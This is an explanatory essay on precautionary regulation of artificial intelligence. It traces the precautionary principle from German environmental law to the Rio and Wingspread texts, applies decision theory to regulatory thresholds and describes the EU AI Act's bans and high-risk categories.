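# Precautionary regulation of artificial intelligence: principles, regulatory models and international coordination

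## What does it mean to regulate AI with precaution?

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity, or attaches conditions to it, before anyone has proved that the activity does harm. In the more familiar sequence, people get hurt, investigators find the cause, and lawmakers respond. Asbestos is the standard example of the harm that waiting can cause. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved the link with lung disease. By the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

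Precaution is harder to apply to artificial intelligence than to asbestos. Some of AI's harms are already documented, such as discrimination by automated systems, but the worst harms researchers fear have not happened and may never happen.

People who call for precaution in regulating AI invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone preventing it. *Precautions & nature* counts at least twenty definitions of the principle, and they are not compatible with one another. Two people can therefore both favour precaution for AI and want quite different laws.

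### From German environmental law to Wingspread

Precaution took legal shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when the country was struggling with acid rain and a polluted North Sea. One stated purpose of its Federal Immission Control Act of March 1974 was to prevent harmful environmental effects (Umweltbundesamt, *Federal Immissions Control Act*). The Danish Environmental Protection Agency dates the first use of the word *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the source of the English term "precautionary principle", to 1976. That year the West German government made precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy, and it reaffirmed this in 1986.

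German authorities already had a duty to avert dangers, meaning damage they could foresee with reasonable probability. *Precautionary principle* (2021), a guide from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, describes precaution as a step beyond this duty. The state can act on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the concern must then refute them. The state's response must be proportionate.

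Precaution entered international politics through efforts to protect the sea. In November 1987, ministers from eight countries and a member of the European Commission met in London to discuss the North Sea. In their declaration, published in OSPAR's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987), they accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They aimed to cut total inputs of persistent toxic substances by about half between 1985 and 1995. They set a much stricter rule for dumping. From January 1989, nobody was to dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and the competent international bodies had seen proof that the material posed no risk to the marine environment.

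States adopted the best-known wording of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, at the 1992 United Nations Conference on Environment and Development. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States apply this "according to their capabilities".

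In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a tougher version of the precautionary principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their complaint that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult job of proving what had hurt them. The Wingspread Statement therefore places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, who must produce the evidence or lose the decision.

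### Weak, strong and super-strong versions

The Rio Declaration is the standard text for weak precaution, and the Wingspread Statement for strong precaution. The environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder went further than both in 2002, describing the principle as a mandate to prevent an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

| | Weak (Rio, 1992) | Strong (Wingspread, 1998) | Super-strong (Blackwelder, 2002) |
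|---|---|---|---|
| Threat that triggers action | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Any risk of significant damage to health or the environment, now or for future generations |
| Evidence needed | Less than full certainty; no minimum given | Some causal links may remain unproven | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood is enough |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On the proponent | On the proponent, who must show that no damage will occur |
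| Do costs count? | Yes, measures must be cost-effective | No mention of them | No |

The row on the burden of proof matters most for AI. Blackwelder's test, read literally, requires certainty, which is an even higher standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. Nobody could meet it for aspirin or for a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks and go into many products). The Wingspread text does not specify a standard of proof, so it allows a workable form of strong precaution in which the developer must show that a system is acceptably safe. However, the Wingspread organisers themselves wrote that proponents "must vouch for its harmlessness".

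The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that restrictions create dangers of their own, so a principle that forbids every uncertain danger also forbids the restrictions. *Precautions & nature* describes such a principle as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, applies the point to AI. If governments restrict development, people may lose advances like those AI has already brought to vaccine research and protein modelling. This is a strong argument against the super-strong version of precaution. Weak precaution largely escapes it by weighing the harms of restricting against the harms of not restricting, but its rule that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction gives a regulator little help in deciding how much to do.

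The dispute stems from two kinds of error a regulator can make. It can restrict something harmless, which is a false alarm (a type I error in statistics), or permit something harmful, which is a missed harm (a type II error). Regulators who act on weaker evidence will miss fewer harms but raise more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both errors at once.

Since 2013, industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle", under which regulators must consider how much innovation a restriction would prevent. In this mild form, the principle only requires regulators to take the harm of false alarms into account, which is compatible with weak precaution. The strong form is harder to reconcile with it. Adam Thierer, an American policy writer, argues for "permissionless innovation", under which new technology is allowed by default unless someone makes a compelling case that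 it will cause serious harm. This places the burden of proof on the objector, while Wingspread places it on the proponent, so no legislature can adopt both for the same product. Regulators have to calculate how much worse a missed harm must be than a false alarm to justify early action, and the answer depends on the particular measure as well as the threat.

### The European Union's legal version

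The EU's treaties prescribe the precautionary principle only once, for environmental policy, and do not define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) supplied the working rules. This guidance does not alter the treaties, but it remains the fullest official account of how precaution should work.

Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect, evaluate the available science as completely as they can, and find that it cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk a society will accept, and doing nothing can be legitimate. If they do act, five requirements apply. Proportionality means fitting the measure to the chosen level of protection, without aiming at zero risk; a total ban will sometimes be excessive and sometimes the only possible response.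 Non-discrimination means treating comparable situations alike, wherever a product comes from. Consistency means the measure should resemble those already in force in similar areas where the data are complete. Officials must also examine the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term; the Commission gave the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. Finally, they must review the measure as science develops, since it is provisional and its duration depends on new knowledge rather than a fixed date.

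The Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so the law treats them as hazardous until the manufacturer does the scientific work to show otherwise. For other products, the Commission wanted to decide case by case whether to shift the burden, and it refused to make the shift a general rule. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, repeats this point. The result is weak precaution for most products and strong precaution for a few classes. The EU AI Act of 2024 also singles out classes of product by setting safety duties for high-risk AI systems.

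EU judges extended precaution from the environment to health. The decisive case concerned the Commission's ban on exports of British beef over BSE, or mad cow disease. In May 1998 the Court of Justice held that where risks to human health are uncertain, the institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent. It relied on the treaty's environmental title, which includes protecting human health among the aims of environmental policy and requires the EU to build environmental protection into its other policies. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes a principle that also covers public health and consumer safety.

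The Court of First Instance (2002) set limits on precaution when it upheld a ban on certain antibiotics in animal feed against challenges from the drug makers Pfizer and Alpharma. It held that the EU institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the antibiotics endangered people. But it also ruled out measures based on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" (quoted in the commentary *Precautionary Principle*) and required a risk assessment first.

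These rulings permit the authorities to act as a precaution, but do not necessarily oblige them to. Morag-Levine (2014) builds her argument in *The History of Precaution* on this difference. In its permissive sense, the principle lets a state regulate despite uncertainty, while in its prescriptive sense it requires the state to do so. Europe has mostly used the principle to defend existing rules. When the United States and Canada challenged the European ban on hormone-treated beef at the World Trade Organization, the Europeans invoked precaution to defend the ban, although a scientific working group had found no risk to health. Lawsuits against EU institutions for taking too little precaution have been rare and mostly unsuccessful.

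Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They combine the precautionary principle with the right to life in human rights law, which may support their argument better than precaution alone would. But they are proposing an interpretation of the law, and the European case law gives it little support.

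### Known risks and uncertain ones

In decision theory, a decision-maker faces *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as a life insurer can. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have only vague probabilities or none. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

Documented AI harms are closer to risk. An auditor can run a hiring system on thousands of applications and count how often it rejects equally qualified women, and a safety agency can count the injuries that a faulty product causes. For a system not yet on the market, the figure is a forecast, but experience with similar systems provides some basis for it.

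Uncertainty covers both mass-casualty misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, only general agreement that it is above zero. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers polled thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence that informed people are worried, but it doesn't measure how often such catastrophes occur, and there is no series of past cases from which to calculate that.

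The difference has legal consequences. In the old German terms, a rule against discriminatory hiring software is largely danger prevention, because people have already seen this kind of damage. Rules against loss of control need precaution in the full sense, and the 2002 judgment exposes them to attack because critics can call the danger conjecture. Advocates can reply with the Commission's guidance, under which officials should take due account even of a scientific minority if it is credible and reputable. Much then depends on whether scientists can produce an actual assessment, for instance by testing what models do when they have the means and opportunity to cause harm.

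### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulation is also hard to time. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Regulators lack information early on, because a technology's effects show only once many people use it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time the effects are visible, firms and customers depend on the technology, and regulators have less power to change it. A company can alter an AI model fairly easily before release, but once thousands of products run on the model, withdrawing it breaks them all. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies.

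Precaution resolves the Collingridge dilemma by acting early, before a technology's effects are well understood. Collingridge preferred "intelligent trial and error", in which designs stay flexible, mistakes do little damage, and a technology grows no faster than people learn about it. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, come close to this. The approach works as long as errors are survivable, which people worried about loss of control dispute. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, present the AI Act as an answer to the dilemma, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to sustain innovation. That fairly describes the Act's aim, but only its performance can show whether it succeeds.

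### The forms precaution can take

None of this settles what a precautionary government should actually do. The European Commission counted even a research programme or a public warning as a possible precautionary measure. For AI, the main forms run roughly as follows, from mildest to strictest:

- Disclosure: developers must tell users or a regulator what a system can do and how they tested it.
- Impact assessment: whoever builds or uses a system must first study its likely effects on people and record the findings.
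- Checks before sale: a product may enter the market only after its maker or an outside body has confirmed that it meets the legal requirements.
- Capability triggers: extra duties begin when a model reaches a set level of ability, or of some stand-in for ability such as the computing power used in training.
- Licensing: nobody may build or release a given kind of system without permission, which a regulator can refuse.
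- Moratorium: everyone stops an activity for a fixed period, or until a stated condition holds.
- Ban: the law forbids the activity with no end date.

As rules become stricter, more of the burden of proof shifts from the regulator to the developer. Under a disclosure rule, a regulator who wants to stop a system still has to make the case against it. Checks before sale shift part of that burden to the developer, and a licence can shift nearly all of it. This ranking by strictness is only approximate, because a rule's scope matters as much as its form. A licence that no applicant can obtain has the same effect as a ban, and a ban on one narrow use may restrict developers far less than a licence requirement for every large model.

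## When is it rational to act before the evidence is complete?

A regulator who waits for proof will permit some harmful AI systems, and one who acts early will restrict some harmless ones. Decision theory offers ways to work out which mistake is better to risk. A useful place to start is signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century to study how people such as radar operators distinguish signals from noise.

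### Weighing false alarms against missed harms

Suppose a regulator has test results for an AI system and must either restrict it or let it through. Either choice could be wrong. Its expected cost is the cost of the error multiplied by the probability of the error, given the results. The regulator should restrict the system when letting it through has the higher expected cost. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this comparison into a threshold. Restriction is the better choice if:

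likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) ÷ P(harmful)] × [extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a missed harm]

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting these test results from a harmful system divided by the probability of getting them from a harmless one. P(harmless) and P(harmful) are the regulator's probabilities before any tests. The "extra cost" of a false alarm is the cost of restricting a harmless system minus the cost of permitting it. The extra cost of a missed harm is the cost of permitting a harmful system minus the cost of restricting it.

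The number of mistakes also depends on how good the science is. Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well current science can tell harmful systems from harmless ones. It is the difference between the two groups' average test scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. At d′ = 0 the tests cannot distinguish the two groups. At d′ = 1 the groups' scores overlap heavily, and at d′ = 3 they overlap only a little.

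In an invented example, one system in twenty is harmful, a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and test scores follow normal distributions with a variance of one. The threshold is 19 × 1/100, or 0.19. The regulator should therefore restrict even a system whose results are five times as likely to come from a harmless system as from a harmful one. The table shows the outcomes of this rule, and of the same rule when a missed harm is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The last column gives the total loss from errors among 1,000 systems, counting each false alarm as 1.

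| Cost of a missed harm | d′ | Harmful systems restricted | Harmless systems restricted | Cost of errors per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 98% | 88% | 910 |
| 100 | 3 | 98% | 17% | 263 |
| 10 | 1 | 44% | 13% | 399 |
| 10 | 3 | 90% | 4% | 91 |

When the stakes are high and the science is weak, a regulator minimizes losses by restricting nearly everything. Permitting all 1,000 systems would lead to losses of 5,000, compared with 950 for restricting them all. Without tests, the regulator would therefore do better to restrict every system, and weak tests barely improve on that result. Good tests reduce losses by almost three quarters. Nearly all of that gain goes to the makers of harmless systems, whose chance of facing a restriction falls from 88% to 17%, while the share of harmful systems caught hardly changes. Developers who complain about overcautious regulators therefore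 have a strong reason to fund better safety science.

When a missed harm is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 1.9. With weak science, the regulator then catches only 44% of harmful systems, because catching more would mean stopping too many harmless ones. In this case, better tests protect the public directly by raising that share to 90%.

By convention, many scientific fields instead accept a finding only if the test would produce a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, however serious the consequences of an error. If the regulator used that standard in the high-stakes case with weak science, it would catch only 26% of the harmful systems, and its errors would lead to a loss of about 3,750, four times the loss under the threshold rule. The best argument for weak precaution is that a standard of proof suited to a scientific journal can be far too demanding for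 a safety agency.

Druzin and colleagues complain that opponents of AI regulation use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for urgent action. In the model, uncertainty is not a reason to favour either side. If the tests carry no information, the decision depends only on the starting probabilities and how bad each kind of error would be. With a 5% chance of harm, the regulator should restrict everything if a missed harm is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and permit everything if it is less than 19 times as bad. This may help explain why the AI debate is so polarised. People who distrust the science rely on their own view of how bad each error would be, and two people whose views differ only slightly can demand opposite policies.

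The costs also depend on the measure. Suppose a ban costs 1 if the system is harmless and averts a loss of 100 if it is harmful. A duty to test the system costs a hundredth as much and averts half the loss. With no evidence beyond the starting probability, the ban is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 1%, while the threshold for the testing duty is 0.02%. Asking whether AI "warrants precaution" therefore makes little sense without specifying the measure. If several measures are worthwhile, the regulator should choose the one with the largest net benefit.

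This reasoning assumes that someone can estimate the consequences of a wrong decision. That is feasible for hiring software. But a general-purpose AI model has an open-ended range of uses, including some its maker never intended, so nobody can list all the ways permitting or restricting it might be a mistake.

### The value of waiting to learn

The signal detection model treats the decision as a single choice, but regulators can often wait for better evidence. Waiting is most valuable when one option is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) derives this result for the development of wild land. A government can
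 build on a preserved valley later, but it cannot restore the valley after building on it.

The argument also applies to publishing an AI model's weights, which nobody can recall. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 10 in the first year, followed by an 80% chance of a further benefit of 50 and a 20% chance of a loss of 100. Publishing now has an expected value of 10 + 40 − 20 = 30. Waiting a year and then publishing on the same information is worth only 20, so publishing now seems better if the developer will learn nothing new. But if research during the year will reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer can wait and publish only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 80% of 50, or 40, which is more than the value of publishing now. Economists call the 20 units gained by using the new information quasi-option value. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic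 policy, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

An irreversible step can still be the better choice after option value is counted. In this example, publishing immediately would still be better if the first year's benefit were above 20. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make the same point about land in *Quasi-Option Value*. Ignoring the chance to learn always makes waiting look worse than it is, but correcting this mistake does not always change the decision.

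Waiting is harder to justify when people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company, for example, drills exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. This strengthens the case for some development, though perhaps only a little. Biologists, on the other hand, can study the medicinal properties of native plants without clearing the land. Both situations arise with AI. Before a model is released, a laboratory can test whether it helps people make a biological weapon, so delay produces information. But how millions of people will come to rely on a chatbot becomes clear mainly through use. Option value therefore supports delay more clearly for dangerous capabilities than for social effects, where a small first release may be more informative than another year in the laboratory.

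Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that expecting to learn more about a risk often doesn't mean we should be more careful today. They compared two economies that face the same risk from a product whose damage builds up with use, where only one can expect better information. People who expect to learn more have a reason to use more of the product now, because they can adapt later, but also a reason to use less, because they may learn that the danger is severe. In the main cases the economists could solve, the reason to use less is stronger only if people's "prudence", the strength of their urge to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

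That condition is demanding. In the most common economic model of risk attitudes, it requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1, and the estimates that Gollier and colleagues cite run from 0.1 to 100. When they simulated a society that met the condition, better information cut present consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if nobody could reduce the accumulated stock faster than it decayed. Better information raised consumption in a society with a coefficient of 2 and no such constraint. Gollier and Treich say that the link between uncertainty and flexibility has "a weak economic basis" once these other effects are considered.

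Their result matters most for harms that accumulate, such as a growing dependence on AI systems. Publishing a model's weights is closer to Arrow and Fisher's problem, and their argument holds even for people who are indifferent to risk. But restrictions can also have irreversible effects. If a long ban disperses a research team or makes a company scrap specialised equipment, lifting the ban will not bring them back, and a regulator who counts the option value of waiting has to count that loss too.

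### Choosing without probabilities

Both of these methods need probabilities, and for the worst AI risks there may be no usable ones. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sees no basis for saying whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe with no precedent from which to estimate a probability, and warns that leaving such cases out could seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis.

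Regulators can sometimes decide rationally when they know only the range of possible outcomes. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having even at the low end of that range. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. It can also show that a ban would be a mistake, as when some use of AI has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. The method fails when both the costs and the benefits could be anything from zero to enormous, which is how many people see advanced AI.

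For these cases, some theorists recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, it seems sensible to take the second.

But maximin can also give absurd advice, since almost anything we do has some terrible possible outcome. Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle (2006)* therefore limits the rule to situations that meet three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

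- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. He thought climate change qualified, partly because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable for the world economy.

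Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, proposed something similar called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When people face catastrophic risks to which they cannot assign probabilities, it makes sense to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. Sunstein is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, so the disagreement over catastrophic risk is narrower than it may seem.

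Loss of control over AI plausibly meets Gardiner's conditions on probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder to meet. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and nobody can say that people care little about those. This is a powerful objection to stopping AI development altogether, but a much weaker one to delaying one model for three months of testing, which sacrifices only three months of that model's benefits. Advocates of maximin for AI have a good case when precautions sacrifice so little. But as Sunstein points out, we hardly need a special principle to tell us to avoid an uncertain catastrophe when doing so means giving up almost nothing.

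In between these cases, the answer depends on the size of the stakes. Sunstein imagines one option with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another with a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first, which gives up 5 units of possible gain to avoid 1 unit of possible loss. That is reasonable only if the last unit of loss is something like the difference between life and death. A decision-maker can also be cautious without following maximin. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists other cautious rules, including minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the good and bad outcomes occur in the same circumstances for both of Sunstein's options, minimax regret favours the second.

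Giving extra weight to the worst case may be justified even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments (2023)* separates two possible grounds for doing so. One is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. The other is risk avoidance, the view that we should give extra weight to worse outcomes even when we know exactly how likely they are. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If that is right, the case for precaution about AI would survive even if forecasters agreed on the chance of catastrophe, and regulators could give the worst case more weight without ignoring other outcomes.

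Some philosophers doubt that one rule could capture all of this. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* argues that a few different precautionary practices fit our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong precautionary principle forbids even inaction and so "leads in no direction at all". A strict rule on medical AI, for example, might protect some patients from wrong diagnoses but deprive others of correct ones. If uncertain harm is enough to forbid a step, the regulator may neither impose the rule nor decline to impose it.

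According to Sunstein, many people think the precautionary principle gives them guidance because they see only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equivalent gains, so the dangers of a new technology weigh more heavily with them than the benefits they would forgo. They tend to think of nature as benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how improbable a bad outcome is, and overlook the wider effects of regulation. Sunstein adds that European farmers invoked precaution out of self-interest, to keep out American competitors who were more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

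One reply is that strong precaution, properly read, applies only to new activities and not to every step. A regulator can apply the Wingspread burden of proof by treating restriction as the default, as medicines agencies do without being paralysed. This reading makes strong precaution coherent, but a rule that covers only the risks of new activities may not make people safer overall, because some patients die while a good drug awaits approval. Defenders of strong precaution therefore need a further reason to favour the status quo, and for AI the best candidate is irreversibility.

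The question is easier to answer under weak precaution, because it also counts the harms that a restriction causes. When governments phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes, some of which proved toxic in animal tests and many of which warm the climate. In the signal detection model, side effects like these make a false alarm more harmful and a correct restriction less beneficial. Both changes raise the threshold of evidence for acting, but the regulator can still decide whether to act.

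Psychological biases can lead to too little precaution as well as too much. Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss should count. Politicians also tend to delay precautions that cost money now and whose benefits lie in the distant future. If people notice dangers mainly by remembering examples, they may pay too little attention to a catastrophe that has never happened. It is hard to say which bias is stronger with AI, because a machine takeover has never happened but nearly everyone has seen one in films.

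### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Even a very small probability of harm can justify restricting a system if the harm is severe enough. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would be a billion times as bad as restricting a safe system. When the science is weak, the regulator should then restrict practically every system, whatever the tests find. By this reasoning, anyone could stop any activity by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome.

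Critics' comparison of this reasoning to Pascal's wager is not quite fair, because human extinction would be an immense but finite loss. A low enough probability would therefore make the risk negligible. Pascal's wager holds that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice that belief in God requires, and when the stakes are infinite, no probability above zero is low enough to ignore.

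Far-fetched scenarios can be invented both for and against restricting an AI model. Restricting it might, for example, delay a cure for the next pandemic or hand the lead to a more reckless developer. If pure speculation counts as a reason to restrict the model, it also counts as a reason not to, so it doesn't help the regulator decide. This is why, as Hopster reports, scholars of the precautionary principle agree that it applies only to "a realistic possibility, rather than a far-fetched fantasy".

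It is hard to decide which scenarios are realistic. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a scenario as unrealistic has already judged its probability, which was supposed to be unknown. In practice, the judgement can be rough. Testers can examine a claim that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen by trying the steps one by one, but they have no way to test a claim that some future system might do something terrible by means nobody can describe. The EU courts screen out this kind of conjecture by requiring a risk assessment before any precautionary measure.

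Many people who worry about AI would add that they do not consider the probability of catastrophe tiny. The first example in this section used a 5% chance of harm and a cost ratio of only 100, and the regulator still restricted nearly everything when the science was weak. If the chance of a catastrophe from AI is a few per cent, the objection about tiny probabilities does not apply. The disagreement is then about the estimate itself, and testing might narrow it.

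### Lost benefits and the innovation principle

Some critics of precaution object less to its logic than to the delays they expect it to cause. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019), an American think tank, complained that some AI policies were "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios" and would slow the development and adoption of AI. It wanted governments to follow the innovation principle rather than the precautionary principle. Thierer, whose permissionless innovation makes permission the default, describes the choice in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) as one between a red light and a green light. He acknowledges many hybrids in between but thinks the crucial issue is which light the law starts closer to.

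The case for permitting a product before the evidence is complete is stronger than its critics often admit. People harmed by a permitted product can complain, sue and vote, while those who would have benefited from a blocked one usually never find out, so officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to restrict too much. Permitting a product also lets people learn from its use, and lawmakers can deal with any problems afterwards.

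That last step works for harms that are small enough to survive and possible to correct, such as a bad recommendation from a shopping assistant. It fails for harms that nobody can undo, and the argument for precaution about the most capable AI rests on those. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance (2025)* concludes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also support precaution, although critics usually present it as the case against. Where AI systems are closely connected to one another and to the rest of society, a failure can set off feedback loops and spread, so waiting could lead to large losses. This argument is stronger for a model that runs inside thousands of products than for a stand-alone tool, because it depends on how tightly connected the system is.

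Eguiluz and Laukyte go further and deny that regulation has to hold innovation back. They argue that good rules help firms grow by giving them legal certainty and winning consumers' trust. Some rules surely do this, but it would be wishful to assume that all do, and a regulator who relied on the argument would stop counting the harm that false alarms do.

The precautionary and innovation principles are compatible in their weak forms, since both weigh costs against benefits. In the signal detection model, they are the two ends of one scale. If a missed harm would be far worse than a false alarm, after allowing for how likely it is, the threshold for restricting a technology falls close to zero and the regulator should restrict it without waiting for more evidence. The threshold becomes very high if a false alarm would be far worse, and the regulator should then permit the technology without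 waiting. Between these extremes, it should test and monitor. The same agency could therefore consistently block a tool for designing pathogens and permit a spelling checker. The European Commission has applied an innovation principle to its AI policy since 2018 without giving up precaution, and OECD's *The PP and innovation* holds that the tension between the two can be overcome, at least in part.

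The strong forms are incompatible because each treats a different kind of loss as infinitely bad. If a missed harm is infinitely bad, the threshold is zero and the regulator must restrict everything, whereas if lost innovation is infinitely bad, no evidence can justify a restriction. If both are infinitely bad, the formula has no answer. Infinite values also violate continuity, a basic assumption of decision theory under which even a terrible outcome is worth risking for some gain if its probability is low enough. People accept such a risk when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. Milder versions of the strong principles, which only assign the burden of proof, avoid infinite values but still conflict whenever nobody has good evidence.

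Herbosch (2026) comes to a similar view from the law on discrimination and liability. He argues that both sweeping ethical regulation and a hands-off policy fail to achieve their own aims, and he proposes narrow procedural safeguards such as thorough documentation and clear accountability. He also rejects the idea that effective regulation requires a trade-off. That is too optimistic if the evidence is fixed, because catching more harmful systems then always means stopping more harmless ones. But documenting how developers trained and tested a system can improve the evidence, so that regulators miss fewer harmful systems and also stop fewer harmless ones.

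## How does the EU AI Act regulate uses of AI before harm occurs?

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires companies to test and document some AI systems before they sell them. A company's duties depend mostly on what its system is for. The Act bans a few uses, imposes safety duties on a longer list of high-risk uses, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest almost unregulated. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on.

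The European Commission at first preferred voluntary ethics guidelines. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, attributes the Commission's shift towards legislation to legal gaps that an expert group had identified, pressure from civil society for binding duties, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. The companies that supported a law may have wanted clear rules more than strict ones. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and a full draft of the law in April 2021.

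### The banned uses

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, counts nine practices that Article 5 prohibits. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover AI systems that:

- manipulate people by subliminal or deceptive means, where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to;
- exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likely result;
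- score people on their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context;
- predict that someone will commit a crime, solely from a profile or personality traits;
- build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV;
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
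- use biometric data to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation;
- identify people at a distance in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions such as searching for abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

These bans differ in how much an authority has to prove. An authority must show that significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely before it can stop a manipulative system. It only has to show what the system does to stop emotion recognition in an office, because lawmakers have already judged the practice unacceptable.

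The ninth ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers added it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, after "nudification" apps had already spread, so it is more a response to existing abuse than a precaution. Nobody may sell a system designed for this purpose. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it.

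### Two routes to high-risk status

A high-risk AI system is one whose intended use triggers safety duties that must be met before anyone may sell or use it. Under Article 6, a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that only assists users or makes a product more efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery now falls mainly under its own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

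The other route is a list of uses. Annex III of the Act's original text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers only specified uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, for example, it covers filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but not booking meeting rooms.

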